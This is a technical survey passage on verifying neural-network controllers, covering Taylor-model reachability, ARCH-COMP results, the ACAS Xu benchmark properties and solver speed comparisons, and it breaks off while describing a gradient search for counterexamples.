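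On [−1, 1], the first-order Bernstein polynomial of ReLU is (x + 1)/2, which is 0.5 too high at 0. The Taylor model is therefore x/2 + 0.25 ± 0.25, the same parallelogram that zonotope methods use. The second-order polynomial, (x + 1)²/4, halves the error to ±0.125. For the robot on a line, the first-order model gives u = −x ± 0.5 and puts the next state in [−0.75, 0.75]. The second-order model gives u = −x ± 0.25, because the squared terms cancel, and puts the next state in [−0.625, 0.625]. Both intervals are wider than the exact star result but much narrower than [−1.5, 1.5].

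The command then goes to the plant solver, which rewrites the differential equation as

x(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s), u) ds.

The solver picks a polynomial to approximate x(t) and adds an error interval around it. It widens the interval until evaluating the right-hand side of the integral equation for every function within these bounds gives results that also lie within them. This guarantees that the bounds contain the true solution. The polynomial and its error interval form a Taylor model that is valid throughout the control step, and its value at the end of the step is the initial set for the next cycle.

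The polynomial records how the command depends on the state, but plain interval arithmetic treats the error intervals as independent. In the example, an error of ±0.125 in the state also enters the command and grows to at least ±0.1875 in the next cycle. POLAR-Express reduces a similar loss of precision inside the network by storing each error interval with the matrices that later layers apply to it, and multiplying them out only at the end.

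Approximating one neuron more accurately does not always tighten the final result. Wang and colleagues compare two cubic polynomials for a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function. The polynomial that approximated the sigmoid more closely gave the larger error once they substituted the incoming Taylor model, about ±0.047 compared with ±0.025. Their tool therefore tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and chooses between them after the substitution.

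*POLAR-Express* presents propagating Taylor models through the network as the way to get tight bounds, but *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes linear Taylor models as often too loose for networks and higher-order ones as requiring too much computation. It instead bounds the network with CROWN and forces the upper and lower linear bounds to have the same slope. Together, these bounds form a linear function with a fixed error on each side, which is still a linear Taylor model, so the plant solver can use it.

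### The yearly comparison

The main comparison of such tools is a category of ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition held with a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, July 2026) contains the latest results. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. CORA used polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models, and immrax uses intervals or polytopes that move with a central trajectory.

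The participants agree on the benchmarks in an open forum and submit their tools in software containers. *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes the automated system that runs all submissions on the same hardware. There is no official ranking.

The table gives the 2026 results, with times in seconds. A dash means the tool reported no result. The twelfth benchmark, a vertical collision avoidance system for aircraft, runs in discrete time and is not included.

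| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 | proved, 0.1 |
| TORA (cart with a rotating weight), ReLU controller | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 66 | – |
| TORA, two smooth controllers | proved, 2.4 and 4.7 | proved, 5.9 and 7.1 | proved, 0.1 each | proved, 0.04 each |
| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | proved, 7.1 | – |
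| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | proved, 4.1 | violated, 0.03 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | proved, 67 | proved, 825 | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | violated, 0.4 | – |
| Airplane | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | violated, 1.9 | – |
| Attitude control | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 7.2 | unclear, 0.9 |
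| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | unknown | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 7.6 | proved, 33 |
| Cart-pole | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 | unknown | – | – |

Violations are quick to find because a single trajectory is enough to show one. Three tools refuted the airplane's property within seven seconds, even though the airplane has twelve state variables, as many as the quadrotor. The time needed to prove a property varies far more.

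The single pendulum has two state variables and runs for one second, or twenty control steps. CROWN-Reach proved its property in 0.6 seconds without splitting the starting set, while JuliaReach split it into 12 boxes and took about four seconds.

The quadrotor runs for five seconds, or fifty control steps, and must settle at a given altitude. CORA verified this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the set of starting states into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six variables.

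Nobody has solved spacecraft docking for the full starting set, although it has only four state variables and linear equations of motion. The spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limit's nonlinear form. That may not be the only cause, since CORA's computed set grew out of control while the simulated trajectories stayed stable. The starting set also leaves little margin. At its worst corner, the spacecraft moves at about 0.396 metres per second and the limit is about 0.403, so overestimating the speed by 2% is enough to exceed it. JuliaReach proved that the spacecraft stays below the limit in seven seconds of computation, but only after the range of starting velocities was halved.

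The cart-pole system, which balances a pole on a moving cart, is hard to verify for another reason. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the property covers ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 control steps. CORA proved the property only for a starting set 40% as wide as the original in each of the four variables, which is less than 3% of the original volume.

The navigation benchmark is the best evidence that the controller affects how hard verification is. Its two controllers steer the same robot and have the same architecture, but one was trained on sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster than the standard one, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained one. On each controller, the times of the tools that proved the property differed by a smaller factor. An engineer who can still retrain the network may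 therefore gain more from retraining than from a faster verifier.

### What changed from 2025

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks and type of server, but included five tools. The fifth, NNV, did not take part in 2026. It was slow on this kind of task. For the single pendulum, it split the starting set into 1,400 pieces and took 99 seconds. It could not settle the quadrotor, the unicycle or the double pendulum.

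The other four tools proved and refuted essentially the same properties in both years. JuliaReach's speed changed the most, with its time falling from 40 minutes to 14 on the double pendulum and from 232 seconds to 66 on the ReLU version of TORA. Its developers had rewritten their Taylor-model libraries, partly because updates to the Julia compiler had slowed the old ones. JuliaReach became somewhat slower on some tasks, including attitude control and the robust navigation controller.

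### How far the times can be compared

The tools ran on the same server, but some could make better use of it than others. Its published specification lists a 64-core processor and 995 gigabytes of memory but no graphics processor, which CROWN-Reach and immrax can both use. CROWN-Reach processed its boxes in parallel, while JuliaReach processed its 240 boxes for TORA one after another. The tools are also written in different programming languages.

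Each team tuned its tool for each benchmark. JuliaReach's error tolerance, for example, ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 0.5, and the teams chose how finely to split each starting set. The reported times don't include finding these settings, so verifying a new system could take much longer than the times in the table.

Splitting is often necessary because a Taylor polynomial is accurate near the centre of a set but may be useless far from it. Xie and Alanwar (2026) illustrate this in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1]. Its Taylor series around 0 converges only for |x| below 0.2, so adding more terms makes the result worse on the full interval. At degree 10, the Taylor enclosure was 30 million times wider than the true range, while the enclosure from a Chebyshev polynomial, fitted to the whole interval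 instead of one point, was only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Their method is too new to have appeared in the competition.

The tools also don't all verify the same loop. In immrax, the network updates its command continuously instead of holding it until the next reading. With this change, the single pendulum's controller reaches the safe range too late, and a simulation confirms the violation. This result and the other tools' result can both be right, because they concern different systems. For attitude control, the immrax table in the 2026 report lists a violation, but the text beside it describes a successful proof, so that result is best left out.

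The tools also label proofs for reduced sets differently. CORA's table lists its proof for the reduced cart-pole set as a success with an asterisk, while JuliaReach's table lists its proofs for the reduced quadrotor and docking sets as unknown. Before reporting a violation, CORA and JuliaReach enclose the violating trajectory in a computed set, because rounding errors could make a simulation inaccurate. CROWN-Reach relies on the simulation itself.

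Manzanas Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks are a compromise and may favour some tools. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Some tools are also missing, including POLAR-Express, which took part in neither year. Its developers, Wang and colleagues, found that it was faster and gave tighter bounds than six other tools on systems with up to 12 state variables, but this result rests on their own tests.

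### Why exact region lists are rare here

Methods such as RPM need a piecewise affine loop, and most physical plants are not piecewise affine. For example, a unicycle's speed along one axis is v·cos θ, which bends a flat-sided set of states into a curved one. More flexible sets do not restore exactness in general. Xie and Alanwar show that no polynomial zonotope of any degree can equal the graph of a sigmoid over an interval, because polynomial inequalities cannot describe that curve.

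Many of the controllers also have no linear regions to list. The quadrotor, attitude control and docking controllers all use sigmoid or tanh neurons, whose activation functions are smooth curves with no switching point.

Linear plants are the main exception. If the command stays constant between readings, the state at the next reading is an affine function of the current state and the command, so a ReLU controller and the plant together are piecewise affine. NNV's star sets and the sets in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* can therefore be exact, but only at the readings. The motion between readings still needs an enclosure.

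An engineer can also replace a nonlinear plant with a trained ReLU network, as Vincent and Schwager did, so that RPM can list the regions of the whole loop. However, the list of regions doesn't account for the difference between the trained network and the plant, whereas a Taylor model includes an error interval that bounds how far its polynomial is from the true solution. If the engineer had a proven bound on the network's error, adding it as a disturbance at every step would extend the guarantee to the plant, but the computed set would again be an over-approximation.

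## What do the ACAS Xu benchmark properties check?

Researchers have timed most of the exact methods described so far on the same 45 small networks, which choose turns for an unmanned aircraft when another aircraft is near. The networks imitate part of ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft in the ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems. Engineers designed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the system that all large commercial aircraft must carry.

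### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu chooses each advisory by looking up scores in a table. To fill the table, its designers modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. They used dynamic programming, which works backward from later states to earlier ones, to score every advisory in every state.

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) describes the table for horizontal manoeuvres, which holds 600 million scores, one for each of five advisories in each of 120 million states. The first version took up hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping states in areas where the scores change smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but it still needed more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware.

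Julian and colleagues trained a single network with seven inputs and about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage about a thousandfold. A small error in a score matters if it changes which advisory scores best. When the training penalised all errors equally, the network chose the same turn as the table only 72–74% of the time. They therefore increased the penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or another one look better, and agreement rose to 90–94%. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on the measures they used. They note that the network smooths out the jumps between the table's grid points.

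One large network takes longer to run than a table lookup. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that splitting the table into subtables and training a small network for each reduced the running time to that of the lookup. The public benchmark consists of 45 such networks with 13,305 parameters each. Together they have 598,725 parameters, almost the same number as the single large network, but each decision uses only one of the 45.

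*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which made these networks a verification benchmark, describes them as an early prototype. Julian and Kochenderfer, two of its five authors, had also worked on the compression. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) uses the same description.

The 45 prototype networks give only horizontal advice, while *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes ACAS Xu as a set of lookup tables for both vertical and horizontal manoeuvres. Katz and colleagues wrote while ACAS Xu was still in development, so their paper can't show how closely the table these networks approximate matches the version that was standardised later. Without a comparison of the two, a proof or counterexample for these networks can't be applied to the later system.

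### Inputs and advisories

Each network reads five numbers about the aircraft and the other aircraft, called the intruder. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a software tutorial, lists their full ranges:

- the distance to the intruder, from 0 to 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles)
- the angle to the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading, from −π to π
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, from −π to π
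- the aircraft's own speed, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second
- the intruder's speed, from 0 to 1,200 feet per second

Angles run counterclockwise, so an intruder at a positive angle is on the left.

Six hidden layers of 50 neurons turn these numbers into five scores, one per advisory. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can keep its course. The other four are weak left and weak right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns, at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

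Two further quantities, the previous advisory and the time until loss of vertical separation, determine which network runs. The previous advisory is clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The time until loss of vertical separation is the number of seconds until the two aircraft are no longer safely apart in height, and it takes the values 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Katz and colleagues write N(x,y) for the network with the x-th previous advisory and the y-th time, in the orders given here. For example, N(2,3) is the network for a previous advisory of weak left and a time of 5 seconds.

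The file names use the same order. The MathWorks tutorial gives the reverse order, but it links to a file numbered 5_9, where the advisory must come first because there is no ninth advisory.

### Properties 1 to 4

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties to check that the networks do not advise unnecessary turns, give consistent advice within a region, and do not advise strong turns when loss of vertical separation is far off. The first four properties apply to many networks. Where Katz and colleagues give only one limit for an input, the other limit in the table comes from the input's full range.

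| | Properties 1 and 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (ft) | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Angle to intruder (rad) | any | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Intruder's relative heading (rad) | any | 3.10 to π | 0 |
| Own speed (ft/s) | 1,145 to 1,200 | 980 to 1,200 | 1,000 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed (ft/s) | 0 to 60 | 960 to 1,200 | 700 to 800 |
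| Requirement for the clear-of-conflict score | 1: at most 1,500; 2: not the highest | not the lowest | not the lowest |
| Intended networks | 1: all 45; 2: the 36 whose previous advisory was a turn | 42 | 42 |

Properties 1 and 2 describe a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft. Both require a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet, an odd figure that becomes round in the units the networks use internally. The copies of the networks in the yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, take the distance in feet minus 19,791.091, divided by 60,261. This turns the minimum distance into exactly 0.6, and the two speed limits similarly rescale to 0.45 and −0.45. Katz and colleagues probably chose the round numbers first and converted them to physical units.

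Neither property guarantees that the network will advise clear-of-conflict. The network selects the advisory with the lowest score, but the properties require only that the clear-of-conflict score be at most 1,500 and not be the highest. A network could satisfy both and still advise a strong turn away from an aircraft nine nautical miles off.

Property 2 nevertheless failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested. They later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. After advising a turn, a network may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. The counterexamples are real, but they show that the property was a poor requirement.

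In property 3 the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In property 4 it is straight ahead and flying in the same direction, but more slowly, so the aircraft is catching up with it. In both cases the network must advise a turn, in either direction. Property 3 covers only half of the nearly head-on headings, because the angle wraps around at π. The input set includes an intruder whose course is one degree off head-on to one side, but not its mirror image. Julian and colleagues noted that the original table has similar values for mirrored encounters, but a trained network need not treat them alike.

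Property 3 is violated if the clear-of-conflict score is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. These four linear inequalities define a single polyhedron of unsafe outputs.

### Three networks outside the scope of property 3

In their appendix, Katz and colleagues apply properties 3 and 4 to all networks except N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9). Property 3 fails on those three. In the results listed in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), ACAS Xu tasks 96, 97 and 98 have counterexamples, while the properties hold in the neighbouring tasks. If the tasks are numbered from zero and ordered by property, then by network, these three check property 3 on the excluded networks.

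The appendix gives no reason for the exclusion, but the geometry suggests one. The three networks cover cases where the previous advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for another 60, 80 or 100 seconds. Under property 3, the aircraft start at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass in less than a second. If both hold their courses, they are more than 20 miles apart by the time they reach similar heights. Under property 4, the aircraft receiving the advisory overtakes the intruder within about nine seconds, also long before they reach similar heights, so "clear of conflict" is a reasonable answer in both cases.

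This can't be the whole explanation, because the same reasoning applies to N(1,6), where vertical separation lasts another 40 seconds, yet Katz and colleagues included that network and proved both properties for it. They may have drawn the line where the original table starts to advise clear of conflict, or where they already knew that the networks start to do so. Either way, a counterexample to property 3 on N(1,7), N(1,8) or N(1,9) correctly answers a verification task but isn't evidence of a defect in the network.

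### Properties 5 to 10

Each of the remaining properties concerns one network. The last column gives the result that Katz and colleagues obtained with their solver, Reluplex.

| Property | Network: previous advisory, time | Position of the intruder | Required advisory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | N(1,1): clear of conflict, 0 s | 250–400 ft away, 11–23° to the left | strong right | proved |
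| 6 | N(1,1): clear of conflict, 0 s | 12,000–62,000 ft away, at least 40° to either side | clear of conflict | proved |
| 7 | N(1,9): clear of conflict, 100 s | anywhere | anything except a strong turn | timed out |
| 8 | N(2,9): weak left, 100 s | behind and to the right, on a similar heading | clear of conflict or weak left | violated |
| 9 | N(3,3): weak right, 5 s | 2,000–7,000 ft away, 8–23° to the right | strong left | proved |
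| 10 | N(4,5): strong left, 20 s | 36,000–60,760 ft away, at least 40° to the left | clear of conflict | proved |

The formal input sets are often much narrower than their descriptions. Katz and colleagues summarise property 6 as the network advising "clear of conflict" if the intruder is sufficiently far away. But the property covers only intruders whose heading is almost exactly opposite the aircraft's own, within a range of 0.005 radians, or about 0.3 degrees. A proof therefore doesn't cover a distant intruder on a crossing course. Property 5 has the same restriction, and properties 9 and 10 allow a range of about 0.6 degrees.

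The input set of property 7 is the entire input space, which explains nnenum's long search for a violation on this task. By comparison, the input set of property 3 fills about one forty-millionth of the space. Property 7 also has a more complicated unsafe output set, which consists of two polyhedra because either strong turn could have the lowest score.

The violation of property 8 comes closest to a real fault. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining.

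All ten properties are open-loop, so they don't check whether a sequence of advisories keeps two aircraft apart. Bak and Tran point out that most verification research on these networks has not addressed that question.

### From ten properties to 186 tasks

Counting each property only on its intended networks gives 45 + 36 + 42 + 42 + 6 = 171 tasks, but the competition has 186. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that the competition runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, a choice they trace to later work by the original authors. The fifteen extra tasks are property 2 on the nine networks whose previous advisory was clear of conflict, and properties 3 and 4 on the three networks they are not intended for.

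The organisers allow 116 seconds per task, so that all 186 together fit into the competition's limit of six hours per benchmark.

The extra tasks do no harm in a contest between solvers, because a solver only has to decide whether a formula holds. But they can mislead anyone who uses the number of violated tasks to measure how unsafe the networks are. Katz and colleagues found 36 violations, of which 35 concern property 2 and so involve behaviour that the researchers accepted.

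### Why the benchmark has lasted

ACAS Xu was part of the first VNN-COMP in 2020, when most of the other benchmarks were image classifiers, and was still included in 2026. The networks are public and use only fully connected layers and ReLUs, so almost any verifier can read them. With 13,000 parameters each, they are far smaller than the largest network in the 2025 competition, which had 138 million. Because they have only five inputs, exact enumeration is possible on many tasks. The tasks are still not trivial, since Reluplex failed to finish property 1 on four networks.

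The mixture of provable and violated properties also helps catch faulty verifiers. A verifier that reported every property as proved would get a perfect score on a benchmark without violations. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark has this weakness because its proposers removed most cases with counterexamples, as they acknowledge in the report by Kaulen and colleagues. On ACAS Xu, such a verifier would give dozens of wrong answers, which the known counterexamples would expose.

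The benchmark has become less informative because its tasks have been the same for years, so developers can tune their tools to them. In 2022 the organisers ran it without awarding points, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), though by 2025 it counted again. The developers of Relusplitter, a newer benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, argue that many established tasks are now too easy or too hard to be useful for comparing modern verifiers. Their program takes existing tasks, including some from ACAS Xu, and rewrites each network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons that can switch on and off within the input set. This doesn't change whether the property holds, but it gives the verifier more cases to consider.

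## Which methods are fastest on ACAS Xu?

A program that finds violations very quickly can still be slow to prove that there are none. Vincent and Schwager showed this on ACAS Xu when they introduced RPM. They checked four networks against property 3, which forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. They compared RPM with Yang and colleagues' face-lattice program, which computes the whole output set, and with the solvers Reluplex and Marabou, which only decide whether an unsafe output exists. Each program ran on a single core of a 2013 laptop. Times are in seconds.

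| Network | Linear regions | Property 3 | RPM | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(1,7) | 500 | violated | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| N(1,8) | 393 | violated | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| N(3,8) | 654 | proved | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
| N(5,6) | 1,143 | proved | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

The region counts come from Yang and colleagues, whose program computes one output set per linear region.

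### Four networks on one core

The face-lattice program takes 13 to 15 milliseconds per region on all four networks, whether or not the property holds. It computes the entire output set before checking for a violation, so finding one does not shorten the run.

RPM takes about 30 milliseconds per region on the two safe networks, roughly twice as long as the other program, because it recomputes every neuron's half-space in each region. When the property holds, both programs have to account for every region, so the one that takes less time per region finishes first.

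At 30 milliseconds per region, RPM would have needed 12 to 15 seconds to list all the regions of N(1,7) or N(1,8). It stopped after 10 milliseconds, less than the average time for one region, so the violation was probably in the first region it examined. Katz and colleagues did not intend property 3 to apply to three of the networks, including these two. "Clear of conflict" is a reasonable output for them, and they may well produce it over much of the input set. If they do, RPM would have found a violation from almost any starting point.

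Reluplex and Marabou are also much faster on the unsafe networks. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs. It treats a neuron's z and its output as two separate variables, allows the pair to violate the ReLU rule temporarily, and repairs the pairs one at a time. If the repairs do not settle a neuron, the solver considers "on" and "off" as separate cases. Once all the pairs obey the rule, the variables describe a counterexample and the solver can stop. To prove safety, it has to rule out every case. Reluplex took at least 50 times longer to complete either proof than to find either violation, and Marabou, its successor, took at least 25 times longer.

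On the safe networks, RPM is slower than the face lattice method because it takes longer per region. On the unsafe networks, RPM is faster because it can stop early. That advantage depends on how Yang and colleagues wrote their program, since the layer-by-layer search in nnenum can also stop early.

Four cases confirm this mechanism but are too few to estimate how often it helps. Only three networks violate property 3, and RPM ran on two of them. The other two cases are safe networks, and both are small tasks. Half of the 45 networks have more than 1,300 regions in the input set of property 3, and N(1,1) has 70,631. If the time per region stayed the same, RPM would need about 35 minutes for N(1,1) and more than ten hours for the largest task in property 1, which has 1.3 million regions.

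### All 45 networks in 2020

Yang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, testing properties 1 to 4 on every network with a limit of five hours per task. They used a desktop computer and gave eight processors to each program that could run in parallel. Reluplex and the ordinary mode of Marabou could not run in parallel, so each used one processor.

The comparison also includes ReluVal, which bounds the outputs with a refined form of interval arithmetic. It works out how strongly each input influences the output and keeps halving the input ranges until the bounds are tight enough. Before attempting a proof, it quickly searches for counterexamples. The table gives the total time in seconds for 45 networks, with the number of time-outs in brackets.

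| Program | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | over 462,208 (17) | over 153,292 (2) | 28,454 | 11,880 |
| Marabou | over 335,933 (7) | over 160,024 (3) | 19,466 | 8,470 |
| Marabou, divide-and-conquer mode | 99,754 | over 89,294 (2) | over 56,322 (1) | 25,110 |
| ReluVal | 467 | 28,019 | 759 | 56 |
| NNV, exact star sets | over 711,271 (31) | over 370 (31) | 7,457 | 1,157 |
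| Face lattice | 31,312 | 255 | 511 | 296 |

Most of these totals count five hours for each time-out. NNV's 370-second total for property 2 is an exception because it covers only the 14 networks whose output sets NNV had already computed for property 1.

ReluVal is 67 times faster than the face lattice method on property 1 but 110 times slower on property 2, and the two differences have unrelated causes.

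Property 1 requires the clear-of-conflict score to be at most 1,500. The real scores are far lower, so crude bounds on large boxes are enough to prove it, and ReluVal took 62 seconds on its slowest network. This margin doesn't help the face-lattice program, because its running time depends on the number of regions and hardly at all on the output condition. It had to compute about 17 million regions over the 45 networks for property 1, at 1.8 milliseconds each, and about 300,000 for property 3, at 1.7 milliseconds each.

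The reversal on property 2 comes mostly from reused computation. Properties 1 and 2 have the same input set, so the networks have the same output sets in both. Yang and colleagues computed these sets once, for property 1, and the 255 seconds cover only the check against property 2. Without the reuse, the face-lattice program would have taken about 31,600 seconds, slightly more than ReluVal. The reuse saves time only when someone checks several properties on the same inputs.

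Even then, they spent their time on different networks. Three networks account for 98% of ReluVal's time on property 2:

| Network | Property 2 | ReluVal (s) | Face lattice, from scratch (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(3,3) | proved | 6,166 | 620 |
| N(4,2) | proved | 7,842 | 933 |
| N(5,3) | violated | 13,524 | 234 |

On the other 42 networks, ReluVal took about 500 seconds in total, and the face-lattice program would have taken nearly 30,000. Running both programs in parallel on every network and accepting the first answer would have taken about 2,300 seconds in total, but on twice the hardware.

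ReluVal's bad cases are likely due to a small margin. Property 2 requires that the clear-of-conflict score not be the highest of the five, so it depends on the gap between scores, which can be close to zero somewhere in the input set. Unlike the face-lattice program, ReluVal has error in its bounds, and it must halve its boxes until that error is smaller than the gap. With five inputs, a few extra rounds of halving can multiply the work by thousands.

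The total times for property 3 are misleading in a similar way. ReluVal's total is about 50% higher than the face-lattice program's, but ReluVal was faster on roughly 70% of the networks. Three networks account for three quarters of ReluVal's total. On one of them, N(3,6), ReluVal took 223 seconds and the face-lattice program took four.

Tuning Marabou or ReluVal would also have changed their running times. On property 3, Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode took about three times as long with eight processors as its ordinary mode took with one, but Yang and colleagues left the divide-and-conquer mode at its default number of cuts. They also used the default search depth at which ReluVal starts checking for counterexamples, although the best depth differs from network to network.

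The comparison between NNV and the face-lattice program is more direct because both compute the same output sets. On property 1, NNV finished only 14 of the 45 networks, and the face-lattice program was about 50 times faster on those 14. It was 15 times faster in total on property 3, but only four times faster on property 4.

### Current tools

These times are a poor guide to the speed of today's tools, most of which try quick-to-compute bounds first and split the problem only where those bounds fail. The best common test of today's tools is the yearly competition VNN-COMP, which allows 116 seconds per ACAS Xu task instead of five hours. Going by the 2020 measurements, ReluVal would have solved about 172 of the 180 tasks that Yang and colleagues set within that limit, and the face-lattice program would have solved 94.

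In 2025, three tools solved all 186 tasks in the competition's version of ACAS Xu. They proved that the property holds in 139 tasks and found violations in the other 47. The 47 violations agree with older results. Yang and colleagues had found 39 networks that violate property 2, three that violate property 3 and three that violate property 4, and properties 7 and 8 add one violation each.

Several rules affect how to read the times. The organisers equalised the price of the hardware and not its speed. Each team chose one of three rented machines:

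- 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor
- 32 virtual processors with a graphics processor
- 8 virtual processors with an older graphics processor

The organisers also ran each tool on trivial networks to measure its startup time, and lengthened its time limits accordingly. Teams received no bonus for speed, so they had no reason to cut a tool's time from ten seconds to one.

The next table combines figures from several places in the report by Kaulen and colleagues. The last column gives the time per task on the first 12 tasks. If the tasks are ordered by property and then by network, these 12 check property 1 on networks N(1,1) to N(2,3), and the property holds on all of them.

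| Tool | Graphics processor | Start-up (s) | Proved, of 139 | Violations found, of 47 | Time on the first tasks (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | no | 0.9 | 139 | 47 | 1.3–1.9 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | yes | 6.0 | 139 | 47 | about 8 |
| NeuralSAT | yes | 5.9 | 139 | 47 | about 18 |
| PyRAT | no | 6.0 | 139 | 46 | 10–27 |
| CORA | yes | 10.9 | 137 | 46 | 12–16 |
| SobolBox | no | 2.7 | 118 (not proofs) | 43 | about 3 |
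| NNV | yes | 14.2 | 71 | 39 | no answer |

The times in the last column appear to include start-up. Without it, nnenum took 0.4 to 1 second and alpha-beta-CROWN took about 2 seconds. These tasks are so easy that the ranking by total time mostly reflects how fast each program loads.

These dozen tasks also show how much time nnenum saves by trying over-approximation first. Yang and colleagues counted 471,882 linear regions for N(2,2) in the input set of property 1, and the face-lattice program took almost 15 minutes to compute them. Because nnenum returns a result about a second after it has loaded, it cannot have visited all of these regions, even on 64 processors.

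In 2020, ReluVal needed between 0.15 and 3 seconds for the same tasks, so there has been little or no progress on the easy cases. The hard cases are now much faster. Whether they proved a property or found a violation, nnenum, alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT never took longer than the 116-second time limit plus the allowance for start-up. All three settled N(5,3) on property 2 within that limit, while ReluVal took almost four hours. They also settled property 7, which covers the whole input space. Part of the gain comes from larger machines, but the computer that Yang and colleagues used already had eight processors, so hardware alone is unlikely to explain a speedup of more than a hundredfold.

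Three tools now solve 100% of ACAS Xu, so the benchmark no longer separates the leaders. The Relusplitter benchmark, whose networks are artificially made harder to verify, still does. In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 171 of its 220 tasks, PyRAT 77 and nnenum 24. Some of its networks are image classifiers, which probably account for much of that gap because nnenum has always had trouble with large networks. Even so, the results suggest that the tie on ACAS Xu is not good evidence that the tools are equally strong.

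The 2025 ranking may already be out of date, since VNN-COMP (2026) scheduled the next edition for July 24–25, 2026, in Lisbon. RPM did not enter in 2025, so its times and those of the current tools were not measured on the same hardware. They can only be compared indirectly, using the 2020 measurements.

### Searching for a counterexample first

RPM's time of 0.01 seconds looks impressive beside those of three programs that don't search separately for counterexamples. Vincent and Schwager did not include ReluVal, which does. Yang and colleagues reported that ReluVal found the violations of property 3 on N(1,7) and N(1,8) in 0.03 seconds each. Their computer was newer than the 2013 laptop, and ReluVal could use eight processors. The two programs' times are therefore too close to show which is faster, and the difference doesn't matter in practice.

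A search of this kind needs no set computations. The simplest version draws inputs from the input set, runs the network on each, and checks the outputs. One run of an ACAS Xu network takes about 13,000 multiplications, so a computer can try many inputs per second.

A gradient attack makes better use of each run. For property 3 it can work with the margin

m(x) = (clear-of-conflict score) − (lowest of the other four scores),

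because the property fails wherever m(x) is zero or negative. The attack goes as follows:

1. Choose a random input in the input set.
2. Compute the gradient of m, which gives the direction in which m rises fastest.
3. Take a small step in the opposite direction. If the step leaves the input set, move back to the nearest point inside it.
4. Stop if m is zero or negative. Otherwise repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then start again from a new random input.

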